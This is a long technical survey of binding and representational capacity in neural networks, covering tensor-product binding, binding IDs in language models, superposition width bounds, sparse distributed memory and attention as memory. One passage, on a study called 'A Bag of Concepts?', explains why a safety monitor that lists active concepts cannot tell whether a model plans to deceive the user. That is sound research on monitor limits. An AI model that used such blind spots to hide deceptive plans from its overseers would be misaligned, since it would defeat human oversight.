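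In one experiment in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), the first half of a network compressed a list of letters into a single vector, and the second half wrote out the list in reverse. McCoy and colleagues fitted a formula to these vectors that binds each letter to its position with a tensor product, adds the results and applies one linear transformation. They then gave the second half the formula's output in place of the real vector.

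When the formula recorded each letter's position from both ends, at least 99.98% of the reversed lists were completely correct in each of ten trained copies. A formula that gave every letter the same role did poorly because it lost the order. The same formula worked well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, which don't need the original order.

McCoy and colleagues also found close fits in seven language models and could use them to edit what a model represented. They gave a model "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" and moved "clever" from the subject's role to the object's, and the model then behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. The formula also worked for combinations missing from its training data, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence, which it couldn't do if every word in every role had its own unrelated direction.

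This is strong evidence that one vector can hold structured pairs and that the model's behaviour depends on them, but it doesn't identify the binding operation. Elementwise products and circular convolutions are both linear functions of the tensor product, so a formula that ends in a linear transformation can reproduce either. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that networks compute tensor products.

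### Attention as binding

Transformers move information between tokens with attention. For every token, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of each token up to that point, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted sum of the values. In *Attention as Binding*, Dhayalkar (2026) interprets the keys as roles, the values as fillers and the weighted sum as a soft form of unbinding. The residual stream then bundles the results.

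Dhayalkar argues conceptually, without experiments, and lists ways the analogy fails. Learned keys aren't fully orthogonal. One head often does several jobs, which causes interference. Attention may spread over many tokens and blur their values together, and repeated mixing across layers makes it hard to tell roles from fillers.

I think a more basic difference is that hyperdimensional binding multiplies the role and the filler into one vector. Attention has a separate key and value for each token, so they stay together without being multiplied. Attention also suppresses noise very effectively because its weights grow exponentially with the scores. If the right key scores 10 and a hundred others score 0, the right value gets 99.5% of the weight. The noise calculated earlier applies to pairs that share a vector, so a transformer can avoid much of it by keeping different pairs on different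 tokens.

### Matching tags

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found a mechanism that works this way. In their prompts, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model must name the city where one of them lives. They proposed that the model adds a tag vector, which they call a binding ID, to the activations for "Alice" and a matching tag to those for "France". "Bob" and "Thailand" get a different pair of tags. To answer a question about Alice, the model retrieves the country whose tag matches hers.

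To test this, they estimated the average difference between the first and second tags from 500 samples, then used it to swap the tags of the two countries. In LLaMA-30B, accuracy fell from at least 99% to 3% or less, because the model now connected Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. Swapping the tags on the names had the same effect. Swapping both sets restored accuracy to at least 97%, and adding random vectors of the same length instead barely changed accuracy.

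So the model uses these tags, but it attaches them by addition. This works only because the items are on separate tokens. If we added the four tagged vectors together, the total would again be the same whichever country went with Alice.

Some expectations from hyperdimensional computing still hold. The model confuses tags that are close together, much as overlapping roles return each other's fillers. Tags can also transfer between tasks. In prompts with three pairs, the original task's tags gave 88% accuracy and tags from a task about fruit gave 80%, compared with 33% for guessing. But tags from a task with longer attributes gave only 47%. Feng and Steinhardt also found one question-answering task for which the model used another mechanism.

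*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) links the tags to a subspace of the activations that mainly encodes the order in which items appear. It shows that changing this order information changes which items the model binds together.

### When there are many things to keep apart

Retrieval by position becomes unreliable in long lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using lists of statements such as "Ann loves pie". They copied activations between prompts chosen so that each possible retrieval mechanism would lead to a different answer. With 20 statements, position determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle, where the positional signal spread over neighbouring statements.

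Two other mechanisms compensate. One uses the word in the question to find its partner, and the other follows a pointer to the answer itself. For one small model, a formula combining all three mechanisms predicted output probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 to the model's own, where 1 means identical. A formula using position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating every statement as equally likely. A simple role–filler code would give each pair a single role, so it describes only part of what these models do.

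Smaller models also make many outright mistakes. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 open models with up to 14 billion parameters eight pairs of words, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one pair. Two models answered over 94% of questions correctly, but the other 14 answered between 11% and 68.5% of 200 questions correctly. When these 14 models were wrong, a linear probe found the right answer in their activations about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight.

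In a similar task with six pairs, pushing the activations towards the probe's answer raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by an average of 17 percentage points. So at least some mistakes happen because the model fails to use a binding that is present. But the probe also failed in most of the cases the models got wrong, where the binding may have been missing, too noisy or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

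*Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) tested whether one token can carry information about several things, the situation hyperdimensional binding is designed for. When Qwen3-32B read descriptions of eight characters in a row, its activations for each character also contained the previous character's trait, in a largely separate set of directions.

If the model bound traits to the role "previous character" with a single rotation matrix, any two traits would have equally similar directions in both sets. The correlation between the two sets of similarities was only 0.34. Errors in the probes could explain some of the difference from a perfect correlation, but a single rotation is a poor description of how this model binds traits.

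The model also used the previous character's information only for certain questions. Changing the activations that held it affected the model's answer to "Who came after Alice?" but had almost no effect on whether the model reported that somebody in the list was tall. A probe could read the trait from those activations in either case.

Bogdan and Lindsey then wrote sentences, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food," that encourage a model to store two pairings on one token. Qwen3-32B barely beat chance on these, and much larger open models, including Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, often failed. Most models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Two of the newest models in the test, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, mostly succeeded even on the difficult sentences. They may have a better way of putting several bindings in one vector, but the test measured only their answers.

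Binding also matters for safety monitoring, because a monitor that only lists active concepts can't distinguish "the model plans to deceive the user" from "the user plans to deceive the model", which contains the same concepts. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) examined a proposed monitor that reads a small part of the residual stream as a set of words. They trained probes to identify who did what to whom in sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse. In three models, the probes were about 98% accurate on the full residual stream but only 57–59% accurate on the part that the monitor reads, where chance is 50%. Probes on a random part of the same size were slightly more accurate.

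Even the 98% applies only to pairs of nouns that the probe had seen in training. On new pairs, accuracy on the full stream was 59–64% when the probe read the noun's own token and below chance when it read the end of the sentence. Dawlah and colleagues attribute the below-chance result to the set-up of the test. The probe had learned how the model represents a doctor acting on a nurse, but had not found a general direction for "the one who acts". Multiplicative binding would make transfer to new pairs difficult, because "doctor" and "driver" would have unrelated vectors even in the same role, but other codes would make it difficult too.

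A monitor could instead look for whole pairs, such as "the model" in the role of deceiver. But 10,000 concepts and 100 roles would make a million possible pairs, most of them rare.

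## How many concepts can one layer hold?

The number of concepts a layer can hold depends on how a later layer, or a researcher, reads them back. Suppose a layer represents a million features, with 20 active at a time. An elaborate decoder can work out which features are active from a few hundred dimensions. Reading each feature with its own dot product takes about 3,000 dimensions if the readings only have to be right on nearly all inputs. If they have to be right for every possible combination of active features, the standard construction takes about 103,000. In all three cases, the number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features, but roughly in proportion to the number active at once, or faster.

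*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists seven quantities called "capacity". One is the number of distinguishable messages a layer can carry. If each entry of the activation vector lies between −1 and 1 and differences of 0.01 are detectable, 4,096 entries can carry about 31,000 bits. Specifying which 20 of a million features are active takes only 338 bits. The difficulty is therefore in extracting the information, since the vector has plenty of room to hold it.

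### Three kinds of reading

| How the reader works | Combinations it must handle | Width needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonlinear decoding | Every one | Order k log(m/k) |
| One dot product per feature | Every one | Order k² log m |
| One dot product per feature | A given one, with high probability | Order k log m |

The result for nonlinear decoding comes from compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics concerned with reconstructing a long, mostly zero list of numbers from a few measurements. Here the list contains the strengths of all m features, and the measurements are the d entries of the activation vector. A standard decoder, called basis pursuit, finds the list with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce exactly this activation vector.

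If the feature directions form a wide enough random matrix, no two different lists with at most k active features each can give the same activation vector. If they did, the matrix would map their difference, which has at most 2k nonzero entries, to zero. That can't happen, because the matrix roughly preserves the length of every list that sparse. A somewhat stronger version of this property guarantees that basis pursuit finds the right list. For any one set of features, the chance that a random matrix lacks the property shrinks exponentially with d. There are about (em/k)^k sets of size k, so d has to be of the order of the logarithm of that number, which is k log(m/k).

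This decoder needs a complete list of feature directions and solves a new optimisation problem for every activation vector. Probes and neurons in the next layer do neither. Garg and colleagues therefore asked how wide a layer must be for a fixed dot product for each feature to recover that feature's value to within ε, whichever k features are active. They proved that a width of order k² log m is enough and that order (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary, so the two bounds nearly match.

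Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, still reads features with dot products but doesn't require them to work for every combination. A width of order k log m is then enough for a given set of active features, the same result that Thomas and colleagues proved for bundles. The k² therefore arises only when the reading must be linear and must also work for every combination. With either requirement alone, the width grows roughly as k.

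### Where the square comes from

The upper bound follows the worst-case argument for bundles. If a probe picks up less than ε/k from each of the k active features, its total error stays below ε. With 20 active features and an allowed error of 0.5, every overlap has to be below 0.025. Doubling the number of active features halves that limit, which takes four times the width, so the bound grows with k².

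The lower bound is harder to prove because it must hold for every choice of directions and probes. The responses form a table with m rows and m columns, where the entry in row i, column j is the response of probe i to feature j. The diagonal entries must be close to 1 and the others should be small. Since every response passes through a d-dimensional vector, the table has rank at most d, meaning that at most d of its rows are linearly independent.

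A theorem Noga Alon published in 2003 limits how small the off-diagonal entries of such a table can be. If the diagonal entries are 1 and all the others are below η, the rank is at least of order log m / (η² log(1/η)). Setting η to ε/k makes this lower bound of order k² log m / log k. A layer narrower than that must have at least one off-diagonal response above ε/k.

One response slightly above 0.025 does no harm, because an error of 0.5 requires 20 such responses from the same probe, all with the same sign. Garg and colleagues show that a layer that is too narrow has such a probe. They apply Alon's theorem to every group of m/(4k + 1) features, about 12,300 in the example, and find that each group contains a pair that interferes. If a line joins every interfering pair, Turán's theorem, a classic result about networks of points and lines, gives the minimum number of lines needed for every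 group of that size to contain one. This minimum implies that some probe responds too strongly to at least 2k features, here 40. At least 20 of those responses have the same sign, so the reading is off by more than 0.5 when the 20 corresponding features are active together.

The bound contains an unspecified constant, so it doesn't give a minimum width for the example. A better arrangement than random directions might need far fewer than 103,000 dimensions, but the number needed would still grow at a rate close to k².

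### Why a bias and an activation function barely help

A neuron in the next layer adds a bias to its dot product and applies an activation function such as a ReLU. Garg and colleagues show that the lower bound still holds after these steps when features are either on or off. Because the usual activation functions never reverse the order of two numbers, the neuron's output can separate inputs with the feature from inputs without it only if the plain dot product already separates them at some threshold. A ReLU, for example, gives the same output for a large positive dot product caused by the feature as for an equally large one caused by crosstalk.

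This is consistent with the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, where superposition appeared only with a ReLU, because that network was trained to minimise its average squared error. A ReLU lowers that error by removing many small errors on absent features, but it helps much less in determining whether a feature is present.

Shi and colleagues give an example with two features that point in opposite directions along one dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU explains nearly all of their variance, while the best linear decoder explains half, however rare they are. The gap widens in larger layers. For m independent features with equal variance in d dimensions, no linear decoder can explain more than d/m of the total variance. With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.4%.

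With 20 features active at full strength, a threshold of 0.5 would misjudge any given feature less than once in a trillion activation vectors. A rare feature can still score low on explained variance, because a feature active on one input in 50,000 has so little variance that faint crosstalk on all the other inputs outweighs it. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a rare feature is missing, and error rates at a threshold are a better test.

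The choice of threshold does matter for the constants. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, derive the exact width at which random directions switch from almost always failing to almost always working, as the numbers of features and active features grow large. With the best threshold, it is

d = k × (√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(m − k)))²

This comes to about 1,190 for the example, compared with about 2,210 if the threshold stays at 0.5. The best threshold is above 0.5 because errors can come from any of the million absent features but only 20 active ones. With so few active features, errors become rarer only gradually as the width grows. A normal approximation suggests that at a width of 1,190, roughly one input in five would still have at least one mistake. Reducing that to one input in a hundred takes a width of about 1,700.

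### Two vectors for one feature

So far each feature has had one direction, used both to write it and to read it. Garg and colleagues separate the representation vector, which the network adds when the feature is present, from the probe vector, which recovers the feature's value. Take two features in two dimensions:

| Feature | Representation vector | Probe vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| French | (1, 0) | (1, −0.75) |
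| Music | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.25) |

The representation vectors for French and music have a dot product of 0.6, so using them as probes would give a reading of 0.6 for French on a purely musical input. Each probe vector instead has a dot product of 1 with its own feature's representation vector and 0 with the other's, so both readings are exact even when both features are active. Errors come from overlap between one feature's probe and another feature's representation, so two representation vectors can overlap a good deal without causing any error.

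Garg and colleagues construct an extreme example of this. They start with nearly perpendicular vectors of length 1, one per feature. They add the same vector of length 3 to all of them to make the representation vectors, and a different vector of length 3, nearly perpendicular to the first, to make the probes. Any two representation vectors then have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, while a feature's probe and its own representation vector have a similarity of only about 0.1. The readings still work because the two added vectors contribute almost nothing to the dot product of a probe and a representation vector.

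These strange arrangements have drawbacks. In the small example, the probes have length 1.25, so they amplify any outside noise by a quarter. In the extreme construction, the proof requires a width 256 times as large. The arrangements are impossible when all the vectors have lengths close to 1, because each probe then has to point nearly the same way as its feature, and different features have to be nearly perpendicular.

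Sparse autoencoders also have two directions for each latent, one in the encoder and one in the decoder, and researchers have disagreed about which is the feature's true direction. Garg and colleagues answer that a feature can have both. Researchers need its representation vector to add the concept to the activations and its probe vector to detect it.

### The widths for a million features

Take m = 1,000,000, k = 20, an allowed error of ε = 0.5 and a failure probability of δ = 0.01. Vompa's formula is the earlier one for false readings with an extra 2 in the logarithm, which covers errors in both directions. With no noise from outside, it is

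d ≥ (2k/ε²) × ln(2m/δ) = 160 × 19.11 ≈ 3,060

For every combination, Garg and colleagues' random construction requires all overlaps to be below μ = ε/k = 0.025, which gives

d = (2/μ²) × (2 ln m + ln(1/δ)) = 3,200 × 32.24 ≈ 103,000

Both calculations assume strengths between −1 and 1. Vompa's also assumes that the set of active features doesn't depend on the random directions. In Vompa's formula, the 1% is the chance, over random directions and inputs, that at least one of the million readings is off by 0.5 or more. In the other calculation, it is the chance that the random directions fail the overlap test. If they pass, no combination of 20 features causes an error that large.

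For nonlinear decoding, Li and colleagues cite a result that basis pursuit recovers a typical set of nonnegative features from about 2k ln(m/k) noiseless measurements, which is about 430 here. Guaranteeing recovery of every set requires a constant larger than 2. The next table shows how the three widths change with more features and more activity.

| Reading | Example | 100 times as many features | Twice as many active |
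| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonlinear, typical set | 430 | 620 | 810 |
| Linear, given set | 3,060 | 3,800 | 6,120 |
| Linear, every set | 103,000 | 133,000 | 413,000 |

The required width also depends heavily on the allowed error. Reducing the error from 0.5 to 0.1 multiplies both linear widths by 25. Vompa's formula then gives about 76,500 dimensions, while the worst-case construction would need 2.6 million. That construction is useless at this error, because a million dimensions would be enough to give every feature its own axis, with no crosstalk.

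Vompa's formula slightly overestimates the number of dimensions needed. A normal approximation gives about 2,630 for the same error and failure probability. Vompa compared this kind of approximation with simulations of up to 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, with 40,000 trials per setting, and the two agreed closely when failures were rare.

A more serious limitation is that the formula treats all features as about equally strong. If one of the 20 active features were ten times as strong as the others, keeping the same absolute error would take about 18,200 dimensions. Vompa's sparse autoencoders revealed such uneven strengths in a language model.

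The guarantee for every combination is probably not worth 34 times the width if the inputs have nothing to do with the directions. Lowering the failure probability from 1% to one in a billion raises Vompa's width only from 3,060 to about 5,640. But a million features have about 4 × 10^101 possible sets of 20, so many bad sets would remain for an adversary to find, and training may have arranged the directions so that certain inputs are among them.

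Vompa's example is "Christmas in July". Christmas and December often occur together, and a network may give them similar directions because each then helps the network read the other. A text about Christmas in July would then produce a false reading for December. Ordinary text would rarely reveal this kind of error.

### How many directions fit

The worst-case bound limits how much directions can overlap. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, discussed earlier with sketching, gives one answer to how many directions a layer can have within such a limit. It maps m perpendicular axes to m nearly perpendicular directions in d dimensions, as long as d is on the order of ln m divided by the square of the allowed overlap.

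With the constants from Garg and colleagues' construction, 4,096 dimensions can hold about 28,000 directions with all overlaps below 0.1, or about 6 × 10^17 if the limit is 0.2.

The Welch bound, from 1974, limits overlaps from the other side. Among m directions in d dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

√((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.0156. Any arrangement needs at least about 1,600 dimensions to keep every overlap below 0.025, the value from the worst-case calculation. This minimum is of order k²/ε², with no logarithm, and it applies only when each feature's probe is its own direction. Garg and colleagues' lower bound is more general because it also covers probes that differ from the feature's direction.

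The same argument gives a minimum for the average squared overlap, which is a better measure of ordinary crosstalk. The average is 1/d for random directions, and only 0.4% lower for the best arrangement of a million directions in 4,096 dimensions. So if features are active independently and each probe is the feature's own direction, training can hardly reduce crosstalk on typical inputs below the level that random directions give.

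### An estimate from token embeddings

Nobody has a full list of a language model's features, so Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, estimated how much overlap real models allow by using token embeddings, which have the same width as the residual stream. Guha calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of tokens in 45 open models. In many of the models, most pairs had similarities close to zero, with a tail of higher similarities between related tokens such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats". Guha set a model's tolerance for overlap, ε, at the mean similarity plus two standard deviations, to roughly separate unrelated pairs from related ones.

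The models fell into two groups, 31 with ε below 0.1 and 14 with ε above 0.2. Nearly all of the second group use the same matrix to read tokens in and to predict the next token, and their embeddings have average similarities well above zero. Guha concludes that the second group's embeddings don't use superposition and leaves them out of the capacity estimates.

For Llama 2 7B, with a width of 4,096 and an ε of 0.0645, the standard Johnson–Lindenstrauss formula allows only about 8 directions. Fitting its constant to simulated random vectors raises this to 277, but the model has 32,000 tokens. Guha took this to mean that training packs vectors much more tightly than chance. To find out how tightly, Guha used gradient descent to spread up to 32,000 vectors as far apart as possible in up to 4,096 dimensions. The results fitted

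m ≤ d × exp(dε²/1.293)

which depends on the number of vectors per dimension. This formula reduced the average fitting error from about 975% to 8%. A version with more constants reduced it to 5.4%, and Guha used that one for the individual models. It gives Llama 2 7B room for about 40 million directions. Most of the other estimates lie between half a million and 100 billion.

The argument about tight packing is flawed because both formulas concern the largest overlap in a set, whereas ε is a level that some pairs exceed. Random vectors in 4,096 dimensions have a mean overlap of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.0156, so their ε is about 0.031, no matter how many vectors there are. By this measure, Llama's embeddings overlap more than random vectors do. The 277 therefore needs no special explanation, and this evidence does not show that training packs directions efficiently.

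Guha also found that wider models tend to have a smaller ε and suggested that they may trade capacity for stability. Random vectors would show the same trend, since their overlaps shrink as 1/√d.

These estimates depend heavily on the choice of formula and cut-off. For Llama 2 7B, the simpler formula gives 2.2 billion directions instead of 40 million, although both formulas fit the simulations well. Even the lower estimate extrapolates far beyond Guha's simulations, which in the wider spaces never had more than about 21 vectors per dimension, while 40 million directions would be nearly 10,000 per dimension. If the average similarity is close to zero, setting the cut-off at three standard deviations instead of two would raise the estimate from 40 million to about 60 billion. Guha calls the cut-off a heuristic and considers the absolute numbers unreliable, but still regards comparisons between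 models as informative.

Embeddings are also uncertain evidence about features. In the models with separate input and output matrices, Guha found that a token's input and output vectors are largely perpendicular, so the geometry at the start of the residual stream needn't match the geometry later on. High similarity between embeddings doesn't rule out superposition in the group that Guha set aside, because Garg and colleagues give an extreme construction in which separate probes can still read representation vectors with a similarity of 0.9.

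Even an exact count of directions doesn't include k, the number of features active at once. If overlaps of 0.0645 are acceptable, eight active features can push the reading for an absent feature past 0.5 when their overlaps with it all have the same sign. The layer might therefore have 40 million directions and still not guarantee correct readings with eight features active.

### Which limit matters in practice

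Solving Vompa's formula for k shows how little the number of features costs. At a width of 4,096, with the same allowed error and a 1% chance of failure:

| Features with a direction | Active at once |
| --- | --- |
| 1 million | 26 |
| 40 million | 22 |
| 100 billion | 16 |

A layer with 4,096 dimensions and a million features can have 26 of them active at once. Having 100,000 times as many features only lowers this limit to 16, and widening the layer to 16,384 dimensions raises it to 107. The sharp threshold of Li and colleagues allows about 60 active features at a width of 4,096, but mistakes are common with that many active.

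These limits apply when every reading has to be right, but a model may not need that. Garg and colleagues point out that the next layer has only one linear probe per neuron. If only 16,384 readings have to be right, the limit at a width of 4,096 rises from 26 to 34.

Nobody knows how many features are really active on a token. If 150 features of equal strength were active, the upper end of the usual setting for sparse autoencoders, Vompa's formula would require about 22,900 dimensions, more than any model on Guha's list has. Those models might have fewer strong features per token than the autoencoders suggest, or they might tolerate some wrong readings.

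A network might also use nonlinear decoding. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out the kind of step-by-step decoding used in compressed sensing, which would let them use features packed too densely for a linear probe or a standard sparse autoencoder to read. It is unknown whether language models do this, and Vompa calls the connection speculative.

Rare features require few extra dimensions. Suppose a layer with a million features gains another million, each active on one token in ten million. The average number of active features rises by only 0.1. By Vompa's formula, the layer needs about 130 dimensions on top of the original 3,060, mostly to keep the readings of the new features correct. But the network still needs enough parameters to write and read them.

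## How much can the weights store and compute?

Trained language models store roughly 0.8 to 3.6 bits per weight, depending on what researchers ask them to memorise. At those rates, a model with eight billion weights could store hundreds of millions of simple associations. Computing new features from old ones also uses weights, so a layer can represent far more features than it can compute.

The limits in the previous section apply to activation vectors, which the model computes anew for every token. The weights stay fixed after training, so they store the association between Mexico and its currency whether or not the current text mentions Mexico. When the text does mention Mexico, the weights turn a vector that contains the feature for Mexico into one that also contains the feature for the peso. An unused association adds no crosstalk to the activation vector, but it still takes up room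 in the weights.

### A memory made of random locations

Sparse distributed memory is a simple model of this kind of storage. Pentti Kanerva developed it in the 1980s as a model of human long-term memory. An ordinary computer memory has one storage location for every possible address. That is impossible with addresses of 1,000 bits, since there are 2^1000 of them. In the standard example from Kanerva (1992), in *Sparse Distributed Memory and Related Models*, the memory has only a million locations, and it works as follows:

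1. Each location gets a random 1,000-bit address, which never changes. It also has 1,000 counters, one for each bit of the words to be stored, and all of them start at zero.
2. Writing or reading at some address activates every location whose own address differs from it in at most 447 bits. Two random addresses differ in 500 bits on average, with a standard deviation of about 16, so only about 445 of the million locations are close enough.
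3. To write a word, the memory goes through the active locations and adds 1 to each counter where the word has a 1, and subtracts 1 where it has a 0.
4. To read, it adds up the counters of the active locations, position by position. A positive total gives a 1 and any other total gives a 0.

This is also a neural network with one hidden layer. Each location is a hidden neuron, its address is a set of fixed input weights, and its counters are output weights that change with learning.

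### Signal, noise and capacity

Suppose the memory contains 10,000 random words, each written once at its own random address, and we read one of them from its exact address. This activates the same 445 locations as writing it did. Each location contains one copy of the word, so every bit gets 445 votes for its correct value.

The active locations also contain copies of other words. Each other word had a 0.000445 probability of being stored at any given location, so it shares an average of 0.2 locations with the word we are reading. The 9,999 other words together add about 2,000 unwanted votes. Each of these votes is as likely to be right as wrong, so they mostly cancel, as crosstalk does in a bundle of random vectors.

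Let L be the number of locations, a the average number active at a time and n the number of stored words. Two words share o = a²/L locations on average, and for each bit

signal = a

noise variance = a + n(o + o²)

The variance includes the first a because some addresses activate more locations than others. Each other word contributes a random sign times the number of locations it shares, and the square of the number of shared locations averages o + o². In the example, the variance is 445 + 10,000 × 0.237, or about 2,800, so the noise has a standard deviation of 53. The signal is 8.4 times that, so practically every bit is recovered correctly.

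The table shows what happens as the same memory fills up:

| Words stored | Signal divided by noise | Wrong bits per 1,000-bit word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 8.4 | almost 0 |
| 50,000 | 4.0 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 2.9 | 2 |
| 200,000 | 2.0 | 21 |
| 500,000 | 1.3 | 99 |

Kanerva defines capacity as the number of words the memory can hold at a chosen error rate. For one wrong bit in a thousand, this is about 96,000 words, or 9.6% of the number of locations. Reaching this capacity requires a smaller radius that activates only about 170 locations, because a full memory works better with less overlap. Kanerva recommends storing 1–5% as many words as there are locations, to allow for imperfect addresses.

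The memory can often recover a word from an address with many errors, because nearby addresses activate many of the same locations. If each word serves as its own address, the output of one reading can be the address for the next, and the number of errors falls with each step. Kanerva calculated that a memory with 10,000 words can usually recover one of them if fewer than 209 of the 1,000 bits in the cue are wrong (Brogliato, Chada and Linhares, 2014, *Sparse distributed memory*). Beyond that "critical distance", the outputs of repeated readings get further from the word.

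### Writing an item more than once

Writing a word r times adds r copies to each active location, so its signal becomes r times as strong. The noise it adds to other words also becomes r times as large. Since variance scales with the square of the noise's size, a word written r times adds as much noise variance as r² words written once.

Suppose we store 15,000 words in a memory whose counters are large enough not to overflow. If we write each word once, the memory returns all of them almost perfectly. If we instead write 5,000 of them ten times each, those 5,000 add as much noise as 500,000 words written once. The other 10,000, still written once, come back with about 100 of their 1,000 bits wrong. Using the faulty word as the next address adds more errors, because it reaches fewer of the locations where the original word was stored. The words written ten times have a signal about 11 times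 the noise. The memory has effectively lost every word written once, even though it had plenty of room for all 15,000, because the others were written so much more often.

In simulations, Brogliato and colleagues wrote one target word to a memory once, twice, five times or nine times, along with between 1,000 and 50,000 other words written once each. After a second write, the memory could recover the target despite many more errors. Further writes helped too, but the gains slowed after about six.

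In these simulations, a word written once was hard to recover after 40,000 other writes, although Kanerva had estimated a capacity of just under 100,000. Brogliato and colleagues suggest that this is because the locations fill unevenly. The formula above suggests another cause. Their memory activated about 1,000 locations at a time, so two words shared one location on average, which makes o + o² equal to 2. The older estimate treats all unwanted copies as independent votes, which is equivalent to using 1 instead of 2. Doubling the noise variance roughly halves the capacity, to about 52,000 words at one wrong bit in a thousand.

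Gradient descent changes a language model's weights in proportion to the remaining error, so a fact that the model already predicts well causes little further change. Repetition should therefore obscure rare items less than it does when every example is added at full strength, though frequent items still have more opportunities to change the weights.

### Hopfield networks and dense memories

John Hopfield's 1982 network stores all its patterns in the same weights. It has d units, each set to +1 or −1, and a weight between every two. To store a pattern, the network adds the product of each pair of units' values to the weight between them. To recall a pattern, it starts from a damaged version and repeatedly sets each unit to the sign of the weighted sum of the others, until nothing changes.

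*Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (Krotov, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) derives the capacity with the same signal-and-noise argument. If the network is in one of its K stored patterns, that pattern contributes d to each unit's sum. Each of the other patterns adds random noise of about √d, for a total of about √(Kd). The signal must be at least α times the noise, for some factor α, so K can be at most d/α². The usual figure is 0.14d, or 140 patterns for 1,000 units.

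Dense associative memories, which Krotov and Hopfield introduced in 2016, hold many more patterns than Hopfield networks. They compute the overlap between the current state and each stored pattern, apply a steep function to it, and use the result to weight that pattern in the next update. With 1,000 units, the right pattern has an overlap of 1,000 and an unrelated one typically has about 32. A Hopfield network uses the overlaps themselves as weights, so the right pattern outweighs each of the others by a factor of about 32. Squaring the overlaps raises that factor to about 1,000, and the capacity then grows with d² instead of d, where d is the number of units. An exponential function raises the factor far more, and the capacity becomes about 2^(d/2).

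*Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) gives the conditions for exponential capacity, with a proof for independent random patterns. Correcting errors in the starting state lowers the limit further, and correlated patterns can still interfere with each other.

These capacities are numbers of patterns and don't account for the storage the patterns require. The memory that squares the overlaps stores a number for every group of three units, while a Hopfield network stores one for every pair. The next table compares memories for 1,000-bit items at an error rate of one bit in 200, counting each distinct number once.

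| Memory | Stored numbers | Items | Bits per stored number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopfield network | 500,000 | 150 | 0.30 |
| Dense memory with squared overlaps | 167 million | 50,000 | 0.30 |
| Sparse distributed memory | 1 billion | 141,000 | 0.14 |

The number of items differs by a factor of almost a thousand, but the information per stored number differs only by a factor of two. Keeler (1986), in *Comparison Between Sparsely Distributed Memory and Hopfield-type Neural Network Models*, compared the same kinds of memory and concluded that the bits stored per matrix entry depend only on the accepted error rate, though he also counts duplicate entries, which changes the constants slightly. *Yet another exponential Hopfield model* (2025) likewise attributes the larger capacity of dense networks to their many more connections.

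The standard exponential memory stores each pattern as a list of d numbers, so storing 2^(d/2) patterns would take 2^(d/2) lists. Some newer designs store more patterns per neuron. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) presents a network whose capacity grows exponentially with the number of hidden neurons, whereas an earlier version's capacity was at most proportional to that number. But a limited number of weights with limited precision can't specify exponentially many unrelated patterns, so these patterns must share a lot of structure.

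The size of a sparse distributed memory doesn't depend on the length of the items it stores, which is its practical advantage. Doubling the number of locations doubles the capacity, whereas a Hopfield network can hold more patterns only if the patterns get longer. Similarly, a transformer layer can have more neurons without a wider residual stream.

### Attention as a memory read

Reading from a sparse distributed memory returns a weighted average of everything stored in it. Each item's weight is the number of locations its address shares with the address we read from. Bricken and Pehlevan (2021), in *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, showed that when the two addresses are fairly close, this number falls approximately exponentially with the distance between them.

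Attention also averages its values with exponential weights. The two operations nearly match if we treat the query as the reading address, the keys as the addresses of stored items, and the values as the items' contents.

The match mainly requires that all queries and keys have the same length, so that their dot products depend only on the angles between them, and that the multiplier β, which controls how quickly the weights fall as similarity decreases, fits the radius of the memory. Suppose a head with 64 dimensions has one key with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the query, along with 1,000 unrelated keys. The matching value gets over 99% of the weight with β = 20, but only a little over half with β = 10. A large β corresponds to a small radius, which lets the memory hold more items but tolerate fewer errors in the query.

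Bricken and Pehlevan tested whether trained models use suitable values of β. They looked at transformers trained on five translation tasks, using a variant that forces queries and keys to have equal length and learns β directly. The learned values lay between 10 and 25, which is between the best value for noisy queries and the best value for storing the most items. Standard GPT-2 models don't have an explicit β, so they inferred it from the sizes of the dot products, with broadly similar results.

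This is fairly weak evidence that attention works as such a memory. The optimal values span a wide range, and their derivation assumes random patterns, but learned keys aren't random. Almost any head that picks out a few tokens without ignoring all the others might fall in the same range. The mathematical approximation is more convincing, but it describes a single attention step and doesn't identify what the model stores.

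Attention also reads from the current text, but its keys and values last only as long as that text, so they add nothing to permanent storage. Bricken and Pehlevan suggest that the feed-forward layers, which contain about two-thirds of a transformer's weights, serve as the long-term memory. They cite an experiment in which other researchers replaced these layers with fixed, learned keys and values, and the model performed equally well.

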